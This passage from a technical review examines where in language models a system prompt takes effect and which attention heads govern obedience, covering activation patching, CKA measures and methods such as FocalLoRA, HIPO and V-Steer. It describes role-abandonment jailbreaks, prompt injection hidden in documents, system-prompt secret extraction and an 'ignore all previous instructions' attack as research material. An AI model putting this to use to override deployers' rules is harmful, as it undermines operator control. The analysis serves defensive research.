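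A failed transfer would be harder to interpret. To check that the method can detect anything, Quirke tried it on a vector already known to carry a task. In Qwen, adding the vector raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a tiny model trained from scratch, a similar vector overrode an explicit instruction, but only in one of three training runs. A conflict between system prompt and user always contains an explicit opposing instruction, and the test has not yet succeeded under that condition in a full-sized model.

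## At what depth in the network does a system prompt take effect?

Two studies from September 2026 looked for the layers at which a system prompt takes effect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured how much a system prompt changes the activations at each layer. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took models that were about to abandon their assigned role and overwrote their activations one layer at a time, to find the layers where this would make them keep the role. The two measurements can disagree, because a prompt may change many activations that hardly affect the reply and only a few that determine it.

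### How many layers a system prompt changes

Usama and Chang gave 17 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 general queries that called for facts, reasoning, creative writing or following an instruction. Each model processed every query without a system prompt and again under each of 20 system prompts. To compare two runs at a given layer, the researchers used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of vectors. Let $X$ hold the activations from the run without a system prompt, with one row per token and one column per dimension, and let $Y$ hold the activations of the same tokens from the run with one. After subtracting each column's average,

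$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens stand in the same geometric relation to one another in both runs, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common. Rotating the whole set of vectors or stretching it uniformly makes no difference.

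Penetration depth is the share of layers at which CKA, averaged over the queries, falls below 0.95. In a 32-layer model, a system prompt that lowers average CKA below 0.95 at 16 layers has a penetration depth of 50%. Despite its name, the measure does not indicate whether those layers are near the input or the output.

Averaged over the 20 prompts, penetration depth ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. It depended less on model size than on model family. Among the Qwen models, it rose from 3.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 18.8% at 14 billion, but was only 20.1% at 72 billion, while Llama-3.1-70B reached 64.2%. The sharpest drop in CKA came within the first 6% of the network in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and within the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and every Qwen model except the largest. By this measure, there is no common depth at which a system prompt takes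 effect across models. Usama and Chang acknowledge that differences between chat templates may distort comparisons between families.

The type of instruction made a large difference within each model. The averages below cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of system prompt | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who answers in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
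| Format | Only bullet points, never paragraphs | 44.5% |
| Domain | A doctor who specialises in cardiology | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence, hacking or illegal activities | 7.3% |
| Minimal | A helpful assistant | 4.9% |

Prompts that demanded a more unusual style changed more layers. The Shakespearean actor prompt changed 61.2% of layers, while the kindergarten teacher prompt changed 36.2%. Safety prompts were statistically indistinguishable from minimal ones, and they still changed few layers in the large models, with 9.1% in Llama-3.1-70B and 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Length does not explain why personas changed more layers than safety prompts, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average.

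The safety prompts were still detectable inside the models. A probe trained at each layer to identify the type of system prompt was right more than 85% of the time at every layer of all 14 models, and 97.8% on average, compared with 21% for guessing. With only 19 different prompts, though, the probe may just have learned to recognise particular sentences. Usama and Chang conclude that a model encodes a safety instruction at every layer but barely acts on it. They describe such instructions as late-stage filters and give this as the reason jailbreaks keep working.

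### Safety rules tested on harmless questions

The distinction between encoding an instruction and acting on it is sound, but this experiment tests it only weakly for safety rules. Usama and Chang describe their 100 queries as domain-general and mention no harmful ones. Even a perfectly effective system prompt rule against helping with crimes should barely change a model's answers to ordinary factual questions.

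The same problem affects their most striking comparison. They found that the prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." changed the same layers as the restrictive prompts and by similar amounts, with an average correlation of 0.997 between the two profiles. They infer that the two kinds of instruction use identical pathways. But permission to answer anything also has little effect on how a model answers a harmless question. And the profiles record only how much each layer changed, not the direction, so two instructions that pushed the activations in opposite directions could produce nearly the same profile.

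An older study, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), also used harmful questions. It paired 100 of them with harmless questions that used the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The study tested eight models of about 7 billion parameters with and without safety prompts. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, Orca-2's rate of compliance with harmful questions fell from 54% to 2%, while its rate of refusing harmless ones rose only from 0% to 4%. For one version of OpenChat-3.5, compliance with harmful questions fell from 58% to 3% and refusal of harmless ones rose from 0% to 1%. If the study had used only harmless questions, the prompt would have seemed to do almost nothing to these two models. Llama-2-chat refused every harmful question even without the prompt, which only raised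 its refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 21%.

Zheng and colleagues also examined the activation at the last token after the top layer. The safety prompts shifted both harmful and harmless questions toward refusal but did not make the two easier to tell apart, which is consistent with what Gupta and Tanwisuth later found in models' replies. Because Zheng and colleagues looked only at the top layer, we can't tell from their results how deep in the network the shift begins. Repeating Usama and Chang's layer-by-layer measurement on harmful questions could show where it does.

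### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

CKA cannot detect one kind of change that is especially relevant to refusal. If a system prompt adds the same vector to every token's activation, subtracting the column averages removes that vector, so CKA stays at exactly 1. A system prompt that worked this way, like a steering vector, could make a model refuse everything and still have a penetration depth of zero. Usama and Chang suggest that a safety prompt may need to change only one direction near the output. If so, penetration depth is a poor way to detect its effect.

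For changes that CKA can detect, Usama and Chang show mathematically that the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change's size. An instruction that alters the activations a quarter as much as a persona does will therefore produce roughly a sixteenth of the drop, and may never cross the threshold.

Usama and Chang compared halves of the data under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They describe the 0.95 threshold as about 300 standard deviations below that average, but (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 is about 16. That is still far outside the range of chance, so layers with CKA below the threshold did change.

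Short queries create a different problem. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that the uncorrected formula, which is the one above, drifts toward 1 when there are few rows and many columns. For two unrelated random matrices with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, an approximation that they cite gives

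$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

With 20 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated random matrices have a CKA of 0.995. Real activations vary along far fewer independent directions than random numbers do, so the distortion is smaller in practice, and many system prompts pushed CKA below 0.95. But the same score may mean different things for short and long queries, or for narrow and wide models. The ranking of models was robust, however, when Usama and Chang varied the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99.

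A large change in activations doesn't prove control either. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) put meaningless padding before the input to Gemma 2 2B, which was labeling online comments. The padding changed the model's activations substantially and made it worse at the task. The researchers also studied useful prompts, some written as text and others learned as vectors. Adding a prompt's average effect on the activations to an unprompted run worked no better than adding a random vector of the same length. But copying each example's own late activation from a run with one kind of prompt to a run with another closed 83% to 92% of the gap between the two runs' next-word predictions. The part of the change that mattered was specific to each input, so averaging hid it.

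Usama and Chang tested causation by replacing the activations at the five most changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, then doing the same at the five least changed layers. They used ten coding queries and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. Replacing activations at the most changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, it moved the share by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least changed layers.

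The comparison favours that result because the two runs are nearly identical at the least changed layers, so replacing one set of activations with the other can have little effect there. Random changes of equal size would have been a stronger control. A count of code-like lines can show whether a persona such as "expert Python programmer" or a formatting rule has taken effect, but not whether a safety rule has. The causal evidence therefore covers the instructions that changed many layers and omits those that, according to the paper, the model barely acts on.

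### Making a disobedient model keep its role

Wen and colleagues tested a case very similar to the garden-tool retailer's. Their system prompt sets up a customer service assistant for AcmeCorp, a fictional seller of widgets and gadgets. The assistant should answer only questions about AcmeCorp and politely decline the rest. The 300 test messages included plain attacks, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions, attacks disguised as stories or role-play, and ordinary questions. The researchers labeled replies to attacks compliant if the assistant abandoned its role and resistant if it kept it.

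They then patched the compliant runs. At layer $\ell$, they replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with the average activation from resistant runs at the same place,

$$h_T^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{res}}^{(\ell)}$$

and let the model write its reply. The flip rate is the share of compliant runs that became resistant. The table gives flip rates for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers replaced only the output of the layer's attention heads or only that of its feed-forward block.

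| Layer | Whole residual stream | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

A probe could separate attacks from ordinary questions at layer 1, but patches had little effect before layer 19. The other four models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same gap. Across all five, the most effective layer to patch was between 63% and 91% of the way through the network, and patching it reversed 77% to 92% of cases. Patches in the first 37% to 44% of a model's layers had little effect in any of the five.

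Compliant and resistant runs usually begin with different messages, so the patch might have carried information about the wording. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues used messages that Qwen3-4B resisted in some sampled replies and complied with in others. The model resisted 57% of the time without a patch and 93% of the time when they patched in the average from resistant runs at layer 24. The average from compliant runs left the rate almost unchanged, at 54%. A random vector of the same length lowered it to 15%, perhaps because garbled replies rarely contain a refusal.

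The table shows that layer 24 does not itself compute the outcome. Replacing the output of its attention heads reversed only about a fifth of cases, as did replacing the output of its feed-forward block. If either component made the decision, replacing its output should have reproduced most of the effect. The signal was already in the residual stream when it reached the layer, so Wen and colleagues call the layer a leverage point and not a computation site.

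### Eight dimensions

The patch at layer 24 replaces a vector of 2,560 numbers, most of which turn out not to matter. Wen and colleagues found the directions along which compliant and resistant activations vary most, kept the first $k$ of them, and moved the activation toward the resistant average only within that subspace:

$$h' = h + P_k\,(\mu_{\text{res}} - h)$$

Here $P_k$ is the projection that discards everything outside the $k$ directions. With $k = 8$, the patch reversed 81.0% of cases in Qwen3-4B, compared with 90.5% for the full vector. The figures were 80.2% and 87.7% in Qwen3-14B, and 72.5% and 81.3% in Qwen3-32B. Eight dimensions therefore recovered about nine tenths of the full vector's effect at all three sizes. A single dimension recovered between a third and two thirds of it. In a variant of the experiment on the smallest model, patching the eight learned dimensions reversed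 85.7% of cases, while patching eight random ones reversed 38.1%.

This is good evidence that the activation carries the outcome in a few dimensions late in the network. As with the favour-seeking persona in Gemma, this doesn't imply that only a few attention heads are involved. It is also unclear whether these dimensions represent the system prompt's priority over the user. The resistant replies were refusals, so their average activation may carry a general instruction to decline. At layer 30, the average from plain attacks also reversed 96.5% of disguised attacks, which we would expect under either explanation. The average from ordinary questions reversed 42.1% of them, so part of the effect came from overwriting the attack. Patching the resistant average into a run with a permitted question about widgets, the company's own product, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the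 model declined to answer, the patch would be carrying a general refusal rather than the system prompt's rule.

The direction of the experiment matters even more for tampering, because every successful patch turned disobedience into obedience. The closest test of the reverse was the compliant average in the repeated-sampling test, which barely lowered resistance at layer 24 and began to increase it between layers 28 and 32. Wen and colleagues found where a patch can restore the retailer's rule, but did not show that a similar patch can switch it off.

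### Where the late peak weakens

The attacks with high flip rates resemble one another. In the table below, the control is a random change of the same size at the same layer. All rows except the last are for Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Flip rate at the best layer | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts from BIPIA, a public benchmark | 69.6% | 13.0% |
| Attacks written by players of the game Gandalf | 65.9% | 31.8% |
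| Two public datasets with more varied wording | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Instructions hidden in documents, main set | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Plain attacks on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 4% |

On the two varied datasets, layer 24 was still the best layer to patch, and patches at layer 18 or below reversed no more than 3.3% of cases. But even at layer 24, almost nine out of ten attacks still succeeded after patching. Averages taken from the same datasets did no better than the AcmeCorp averages, which reversed 18.9%, so a mismatch between the AcmeCorp attacks and these datasets can't explain the weak effect. Averaging over many different phrasings probably obscures what the individual runs have in common.

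For instructions hidden in documents, the patch in the main experiment did no better than random noise, even at its best layer. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the average they used, which they computed over documents on 300 topics. In a smaller pilot, they used the average from plain attacks instead, and it reversed 95.5% of 44 cases at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for the pilot's own average. This suggests that the same late activations matter for hidden instructions too, but the pilot used different texts, with a framing that the model gave in to almost three times as often.

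The patch had practically no effect on the model in the table's last row, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the peak moved to layer 31 and the flip rate fell to 21%. When Mistral-7B acted as an agent, using tools over several steps, no single-token patch had more effect than the random control. People increasingly use open-weight models in these settings. Wen and colleagues suggest that in reasoning models and agents the decision may be spread over many generated tokens, which would leave no single activation to patch.

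### Why a patch at the last token works only late

The late peak also depends on Wen and colleagues' choice to patch only the last token of the prompt. The system prompt and the attack are at earlier positions, so a patch at layer 8 leaves both intact. Attention heads in later layers can then copy the same information to the last position again and undo the patch. Patching this position can therefore have a lasting effect only after most of the copying is done, even if earlier layers contribute a lot.

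Work on other tasks supports this explanation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images and use a special token to give the answer. It reports that patching this token changed the answer only in the final layers, whereas patching the positions that showed the objects worked in early and middle layers. An experimenter who had patched only the answer token would have wrongly concluded that the network counts in its final layers. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), switching off all attention from layer 16 of 32 or earlier ruined three-digit addition, but switching it off only after layer 16 left addition essentially intact, because the last token already had the information it needed.

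How early the copying ends depends on the task. When *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers, models often still performed well on three of four datasets, but their accuracy on mathematics exercises fell to chance. Nobody has run the equivalent test on conflicts between a system prompt and a user. It would show the layer after which the last token no longer has to attend to the deployer's rule.

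Patching one site at a time can also miss joint effects, much as single ablations miss backup heads. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses this mathematically and shows that, in one idealised class of models where the patched sites affect one another linearly, single-site patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions along which the models may differ if there are two sites, and 71.4% if there are five. A layer that appears to have no effect in Wen's sweep may therefore contribute in combination with others.

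### Encoded early, gathered in the middle, used late

The gap between encoding and use also appears outside system prompts. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read three facts about a sequence of brackets from a small network. Removing two of these facts had almost no effect on the network's performance, but blocking access to the third destroyed it.

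*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The model talked with partners whose expertise, from high-school student to professor, it had to infer from their style. Probes read the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. Adding the difference between two levels to the activations at layer 8 moved a probe at the final layer only 1% of the way from one level to the other, while the same kind of intervention at layer 36 moved it 86% of the way. By layer 40, probes could barely read the partner's level, even though interventions there were highly effective. The model's own level, assigned by its system prompt, remained readable throughout. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and it too intervened only at the final position.

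Wen's own results suggest that the effect builds up around the middle of the network. In conversations that began with an innocent exchange before the attack, the flip rate was 11.3% at layer 16 (44% of the way up), 66.1% at layer 20 (56%) and 87.1% at layer 24 (67%). Most of the rise comes between layers 16 and 20, which is easier to reconcile with studies that find middle layers especially sensitive to conflicts between instructions. A model's activations may also reveal whether the deployer or the user will win such a conflict, even if the model does not generally favour the deployer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports this for Llama-3.1-8B, which usually follows the user.

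Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, offer the most direct evidence for a sequence of stages. They compared a pre-trained model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. First they measured how an instruction changes the fine-tuned model's activations at a chosen layer, which gave them a direction. Then they moved the fine-tuned weights of a single attention head or neuron $c$ into the pre-trained model and calculated

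$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{pre-trained model with } c\text{'s new weights}) - F(\text{pre-trained model})}{F(\text{fine-tuned model}) - F(\text{pre-trained model})}$$

where $F$ is the similarity between the model's activation at the chosen layer and the instruction direction. (They average this ratio over many inputs.) A value of 1 means that the new weights of one component are enough to close the whole gap. Replacing a component's activation instead of its weights gives a corresponding score for its role while the model runs.

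The two scores picked out different layers. Components in shallow layers mattered for their weights, while attention heads in middle layers mattered for their activations, because they gathered signals from earlier layers and passed them on. Later components turned the result into words. Part of this order comes from the method, since Sun and colleagues classify everything after the chosen layer as execution. They also studied instruction following in general, not conflicts between a system prompt and a user. Still, their account fits the rest of the evidence better than the idea of a single decision point does. A model can encode the deployer's rule from the first layer, collect its influence over the middle layers and act on it in the late layers. None of these studies has followed one conflict through all three stages in the same model.

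Models seem to learn to recognise attacks during pre-training, while later training changes how they respond. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with its pre-trained version, which had no instruction tuning. In both, probes at layer 1 separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly. But the pre-trained version complied with 65% of attacks and the tuned version with 28%. Tuning also increased the distance between the average layer 32 activations for compliant and resistant responses by 74%.

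That later training puts the retailer's rule ahead of the customer's request, and Wen's patches do not show which weights it changed. Someone who can alter activations while Qwen3-4B runs can intervene effectively at layer 24. But the signal there comes from earlier layers, so many of the weights that produce it must be in those layers, and retraining layer 24 alone would not necessarily have the same effect as patching it.

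## Does obedience to the system prompt depend on a few attention heads?

The retailer's rule can affect the reply only through attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and the rule's priority over a customer's request might depend on a dozen of them or on hundreds. Researchers usually search for the important heads by first examining where heads attend when instructions conflict, but a more recent method starts with what each head contributes to the prediction of the next word.

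### Heads whose attention shifts under conflict

*Don't Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compares attention in prompts where the system and user instructions agree with attention in prompts where they conflict. Some heads behaved very differently in the two cases. The researchers call these focal heads, and their method, FocalLoRA, trains only them.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), who include four of the same researchers, give a formula for a score of this kind in a closely related paper, *Diagnose, Localize, Align*. They had a language model write pairs of prompts with the same rule in the system message. The user's message fits the rule in one prompt and contradicts it in the other. In one example, the system message requires the number 1, and the conflicting user message requires the number 2.

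For each head, let $A$ be the table of its attention weights, in which row $t$ lists how much position $t$ attends to each position up to its own. The score compares $A_c$, from the conflicting prompt, with $A_n$, from the compatible one, in three ways:

$$\Delta_{\text{mag}} = \lVert A_c - A_n \rVert_1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \cos(A_c, A_n)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(A_c[t] \,\|\, A_n[t]\big) + D_{KL}\big(A_n[t] \,\|\, A_c[t]\big)\Big]$$

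$\Delta_{\text{mag}}$ adds up the absolute changes in all the weights. $\Delta_{\text{dir}}$ treats each table as one long vector and measures the angle between the two. $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and averages it over the $m$ positions. After averaging over the dataset and rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 across heads, Wan and colleagues combine them into a drift score,

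$$S = \lambda_{\text{mag}}\Delta_{\text{mag}} + \lambda_{\text{dir}}\Delta_{\text{dir}} + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\Delta_{\text{dist}}$$

with weights $\lambda$ that add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position gives 80% of its attention to a system token and 20% to a user token when the instructions agree, and 50% to each when they conflict. For this one row, before rescaling, $\Delta_{\text{mag}}$ is 0.60, $\Delta_{\text{dir}}$ is 0.14 and $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ is 0.21.

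The heads with the highest drift scores cluster in layers 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Wan and colleagues call these middle layers, although the Qwen cluster is roughly 70% to 80% of the way up the model's 28 layers. The clusters fit reasonably well with Wen and colleagues' patching results, where the effect of a patch grew through the middle of the network and peaked about two thirds of the way up or later.

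But a high drift score is weak evidence that a head helps determine which instruction the model follows, because the score doesn't show whether the head's attention shifted toward the deployer's rule or away from it. In the invented example, a head whose attention to the system token rose from 20% to 50% would get the same score as the one whose attention fell from 80% to 50%.

The conflicting and compatible prompts also differ in style. Wan and colleagues asked for conflicting user messages that contain an opposing "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION" in capitals, while the compatible messages contain a request that fits the rule. A head that responds to capital letters or forceful wording would drift between the two even if it played no part in resolving conflicts.

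Such shifts in attention can be misleading. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examined harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak text. Attention consistently shifted toward the wrappers, but by about as much when the model refused as when it complied. The shift therefore showed that a wrapper was present but did not predict whether the model would comply. The same could well be true of conflicts between a system prompt and a user. In the sycophancy study by Jain and colleagues, removing the head whose attention had shifted most barely changed the output.

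### Training the selected heads

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to, and it gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. As Shi and colleagues describe it, FocalLoRA trains only the matrices that produce queries and keys in the focal heads, with an objective that rewards attention to the system text. The training therefore changes which positions these heads attend to, but not what they copy from those positions.

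In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this meant training 0.0188% of the parameters, or about 1.5 million. Shi and colleagues report a 35.52% gain in compliance with system instructions, which shows that training very few parameters can strengthen obedience. If the same training on an equal number of random heads achieved much less, that would also show that the focal heads are special.

Wan and colleagues made a similar comparison using whole layers. They used pairs of better and worse responses to train LoRA add-ons to the attention matrices, first in the high-drift layers and then in random layers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in AutoGen, a framework in which several copies of a model work together in different roles. As the copies answered exam questions together, a language model rated how well each one kept to its role, from 1 to 5.

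| Exam | No extra training | Random layers trained | High-drift layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 3.03 | 3.30 | 3.69 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 1.81 | 2.21 | 2.66 |
| SciBench (college science) | 2.21 | 2.10 | 2.68 |

Training random layers produced 41% of the gain on MedQA, 47% on GPQA and none on SciBench. The high-drift layers were better to train, but on two of the three exams a good part of the improvement didn't depend on choosing them. Accuracy on GPQA rose from 7.8% to 11.7% with random layers and to 12.1% with high-drift layers, which is hardly a difference. Exam questions also rarely contradict a system prompt, so the ratings measure how well a model stays in its role in ordinary use more than how it responds when a user's request conflicts with the prompt.

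*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) proposes choosing attention heads for safety training partly by how strongly that training would interfere with the model's general usefulness. A head can therefore be a good choice simply because changing it does little harm to usefulness, whether or not obedience to the system prompt depends on it.

The gains from FocalLoRA also failed to carry over to another test. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo et al., 2026) applied FocalLoRA to five small open-weight models and tested them on realistic system prompts. In one case, the system prompt allowed the model to reply only with questions, and the user asked for a fact. A language model scored compliance with the system prompt from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores on prompts where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. Split-Softmax is an older method that boosts attention to the system prompt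 while the model runs, and HIPO is the paper's own training method.

| Model | Original | FocalLoRA | Split-Softmax | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

FocalLoRA lowered compliance in all five models. The test set has only about 100 conflicts, so the drops of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The larger drops in Phi and Llama look like general damage, because compliance also fell when the system prompt and user agreed, from 0.64 to 0.54 in Phi and from 0.67 to 0.51 in Llama. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and Shi and colleagues had not tuned FocalLoRA for these models and data, so better tuning might have reduced the harm. Still, if a few heads controlled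 obedience in general, training them to attend to the system prompt should have helped at least one of these models.

### More obedience with almost the same attention

HIPO trains all of a model's weights by reinforcement learning. A judge model scores each reply twice, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness to the user. Training maximises average usefulness, $J_{\text{user}}$, on the condition that average compliance, $J_{\text{sys}}$, reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.7:

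$$\max_\theta J_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) \ge \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. (The full objective also penalises large departures from the original model.) In practice the training signal is usefulness plus $\lambda$ times compliance, and $\lambda$ changes after each batch of replies:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(\bar r_{\text{sys}} - \tau)\big)$$

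where $\bar r_{\text{sys}}$ is the batch's average compliance and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. When compliance is too low, $\lambda$ grows and compliance counts for more. Rewarding compliance alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's score in conflicts to 0.85, but its usefulness fell from 0.35 to 0.21. With HIPO, its usefulness rose to 0.56.

Chen and colleagues then measured attention in Qwen3-1.7B before and after training. For 200 test prompts, they measured attention from the last token before the reply, using the heads in each layer that attend farthest back. These heads gave 82.2% of their attention to the system prompt before training and 82.7% after it, while the share given to the user's message fell from 9.9% to 9.5%. They call the shift systematic and statistically significant and present it as the mechanism behind HIPO's success, though they concede that attention weights do not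 prove causation.

A shift of half a percentage point is a weak explanation for a rise in compliance from 0.56 to 0.70. The original model already gave the system prompt more than eight times as much of this attention as it gave the user's message, and it still complied poorly. The high starting share is partly due to the method, because heads that attend far back will attend to the system prompt at the start of the sequence, and models often give the first few tokens a lot of attention whatever they contain. This makes the measurement even less informative about which message the model prioritizes. HIPO more probably changed what the model does with the system prompt after reading it.

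When the system prompt and user agreed, Qwen3-1.7B's compliance also rose, from 0.59 to 0.72, almost as much as in conflicts. In the other four models, the gains with and without conflict also differed by no more than 0.03. HIPO seems mainly to have made the models better at following system prompts, whether or not the user's instructions conflicted with them.

### Tracing a word back to the prompt

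An attention head's effect on the reply depends on how much attention it gives each token and what it copies from that token. Direct logit attribution takes both into account. Zeng and colleagues use it in V-Steer, a method for strengthening the system prompt's influence while a model runs.

Suppose that the system prompt requires English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to begin its reply with "Je". The model stores a vector $r_y$ for every possible next token $y$ and computes the token's score as the dot product of $r_y$ with the residual stream at the last position, after the top layer. Both the residual stream and each head's output are sums, so (apart from some rescaling) the attention heads' share of the score splits into one term for each head and position. The part of the score for "Je" that comes from position $t$ through head $h$ is

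$$c_{h,t} = \alpha_{h,t}\; r_y \cdot (W_h v_{h,t})$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention weight, $v_{h,t}$ is the vector that the head copies, called the value vector, and $W_h$ is the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. Adding up $c_{h,t}$ over the tokens of the system instruction gives the system's contribution through that head, $\phi_{\text{sys}}$. The same sum over the user's conflicting instruction gives $\phi_{\text{user}}$. V-Steer selects a head if

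$$\phi_{\text{user}} > \phi_{\text{sys}} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. In the example, these are the heads through which the user's instruction supports "Je" more than the system instruction does.

The attribution counts only a head's direct effect on the next word and ignores what later layers do with its output. This matters little for V-Steer, because a more compute-intensive method that follows the effect through later layers gave nearly identical results. The attribution may also credit the user with some information that came from the deployer. Tokens in the user's message come after the system prompt, so by the middle of the network their vectors may already contain information that earlier heads copied from the system prompt.

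### Turning up the system prompt

In the selected heads, V-Steer multiplies the value vectors of the system instruction by $1 + \gamma_+$ (3.5 by default) and those of the conflicting user instruction by $1 - \gamma_-$ (0.25 by default). For example, if the system instruction adds −0.2 to the score for the French word "Je" through one head and the user's instruction adds +0.6, the head raises the score by 0.4. After the edit, the contributions are −0.7 and +0.15, so the head lowers the score by 0.55. The model keeps the edited vectors in memory for the rest of the conversation, so a single edit affects the whole reply without changing the weights.

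In the formatting conflicts of *Control Illusion*, V-Steer raised compliance with the system prompt from 4.3–17.8% to 70.2–92.0% across Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The system prompt evidently reaches these models' inner layers in a usable form but gets too little weight there.

On *IHEval*, with its wider range of tasks, the results for Llama-3.1-8B were uneven:

| Task | In conflict | In conflict, with V-Steer | Same task, single message |
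|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules, one turn | 14.5% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| Extracting information from text | 21.8% | 51.6% | 84.4% |
| Resisting attempts to take over the model | 19.2% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| Keeping the system prompt's contents secret | 11.3% | 19.4% | 68.2% |

V-Steer almost closed the gap for formatting rules but did little for keeping secrets. Zeng and colleagues suggest that keeping a secret differs from carrying out an instruction because the model has to withhold information. Amplifying a passage that contains both a password and an order not to reveal it also amplifies the password.

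Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the selected heads have anything to do with rank. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. With short instructions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's 42.1% of the time. When V-Steer amplified the intern's instruction and weakened the CEO's, that fell to 14.9%. No role tag separated the two instructions, so the edit cannot have worked by repairing a mechanism that ranks system above user. It seems to increase or reduce the influence of whichever passage the experimenter marks.

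### Steering all the heads or only some

Zeng and colleagues checked their selection of heads by applying the same edit to different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The "long" rules state the same requirements in more words. In the columns marked "repeated", the system prompt also contains the user's task. The last column gives the share of replies that degenerated into repeating a phrase.

| Heads steered | Short rules | Short, repeated | Long rules | Long, repeated | Degenerate replies |
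|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 6.6% | 10.8% | 7.3% | not given |
| Selected | 83.5% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 86.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 69.2% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 0.35% |
| All except the selected | 5.4% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.38% |

Steering every head worked no better than steering only the selected ones, and steering only the other heads had little effect. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their method finds the heads that drive the conflict, and it clearly does better than chance.

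The failure of the unselected heads follows in part from how V-Steer chooses, however. The edit changes a head's direct contribution to the score for "Je" by

$$\gamma_+\,\phi_{\text{sys}} - \gamma_-\,\phi_{\text{user}}$$

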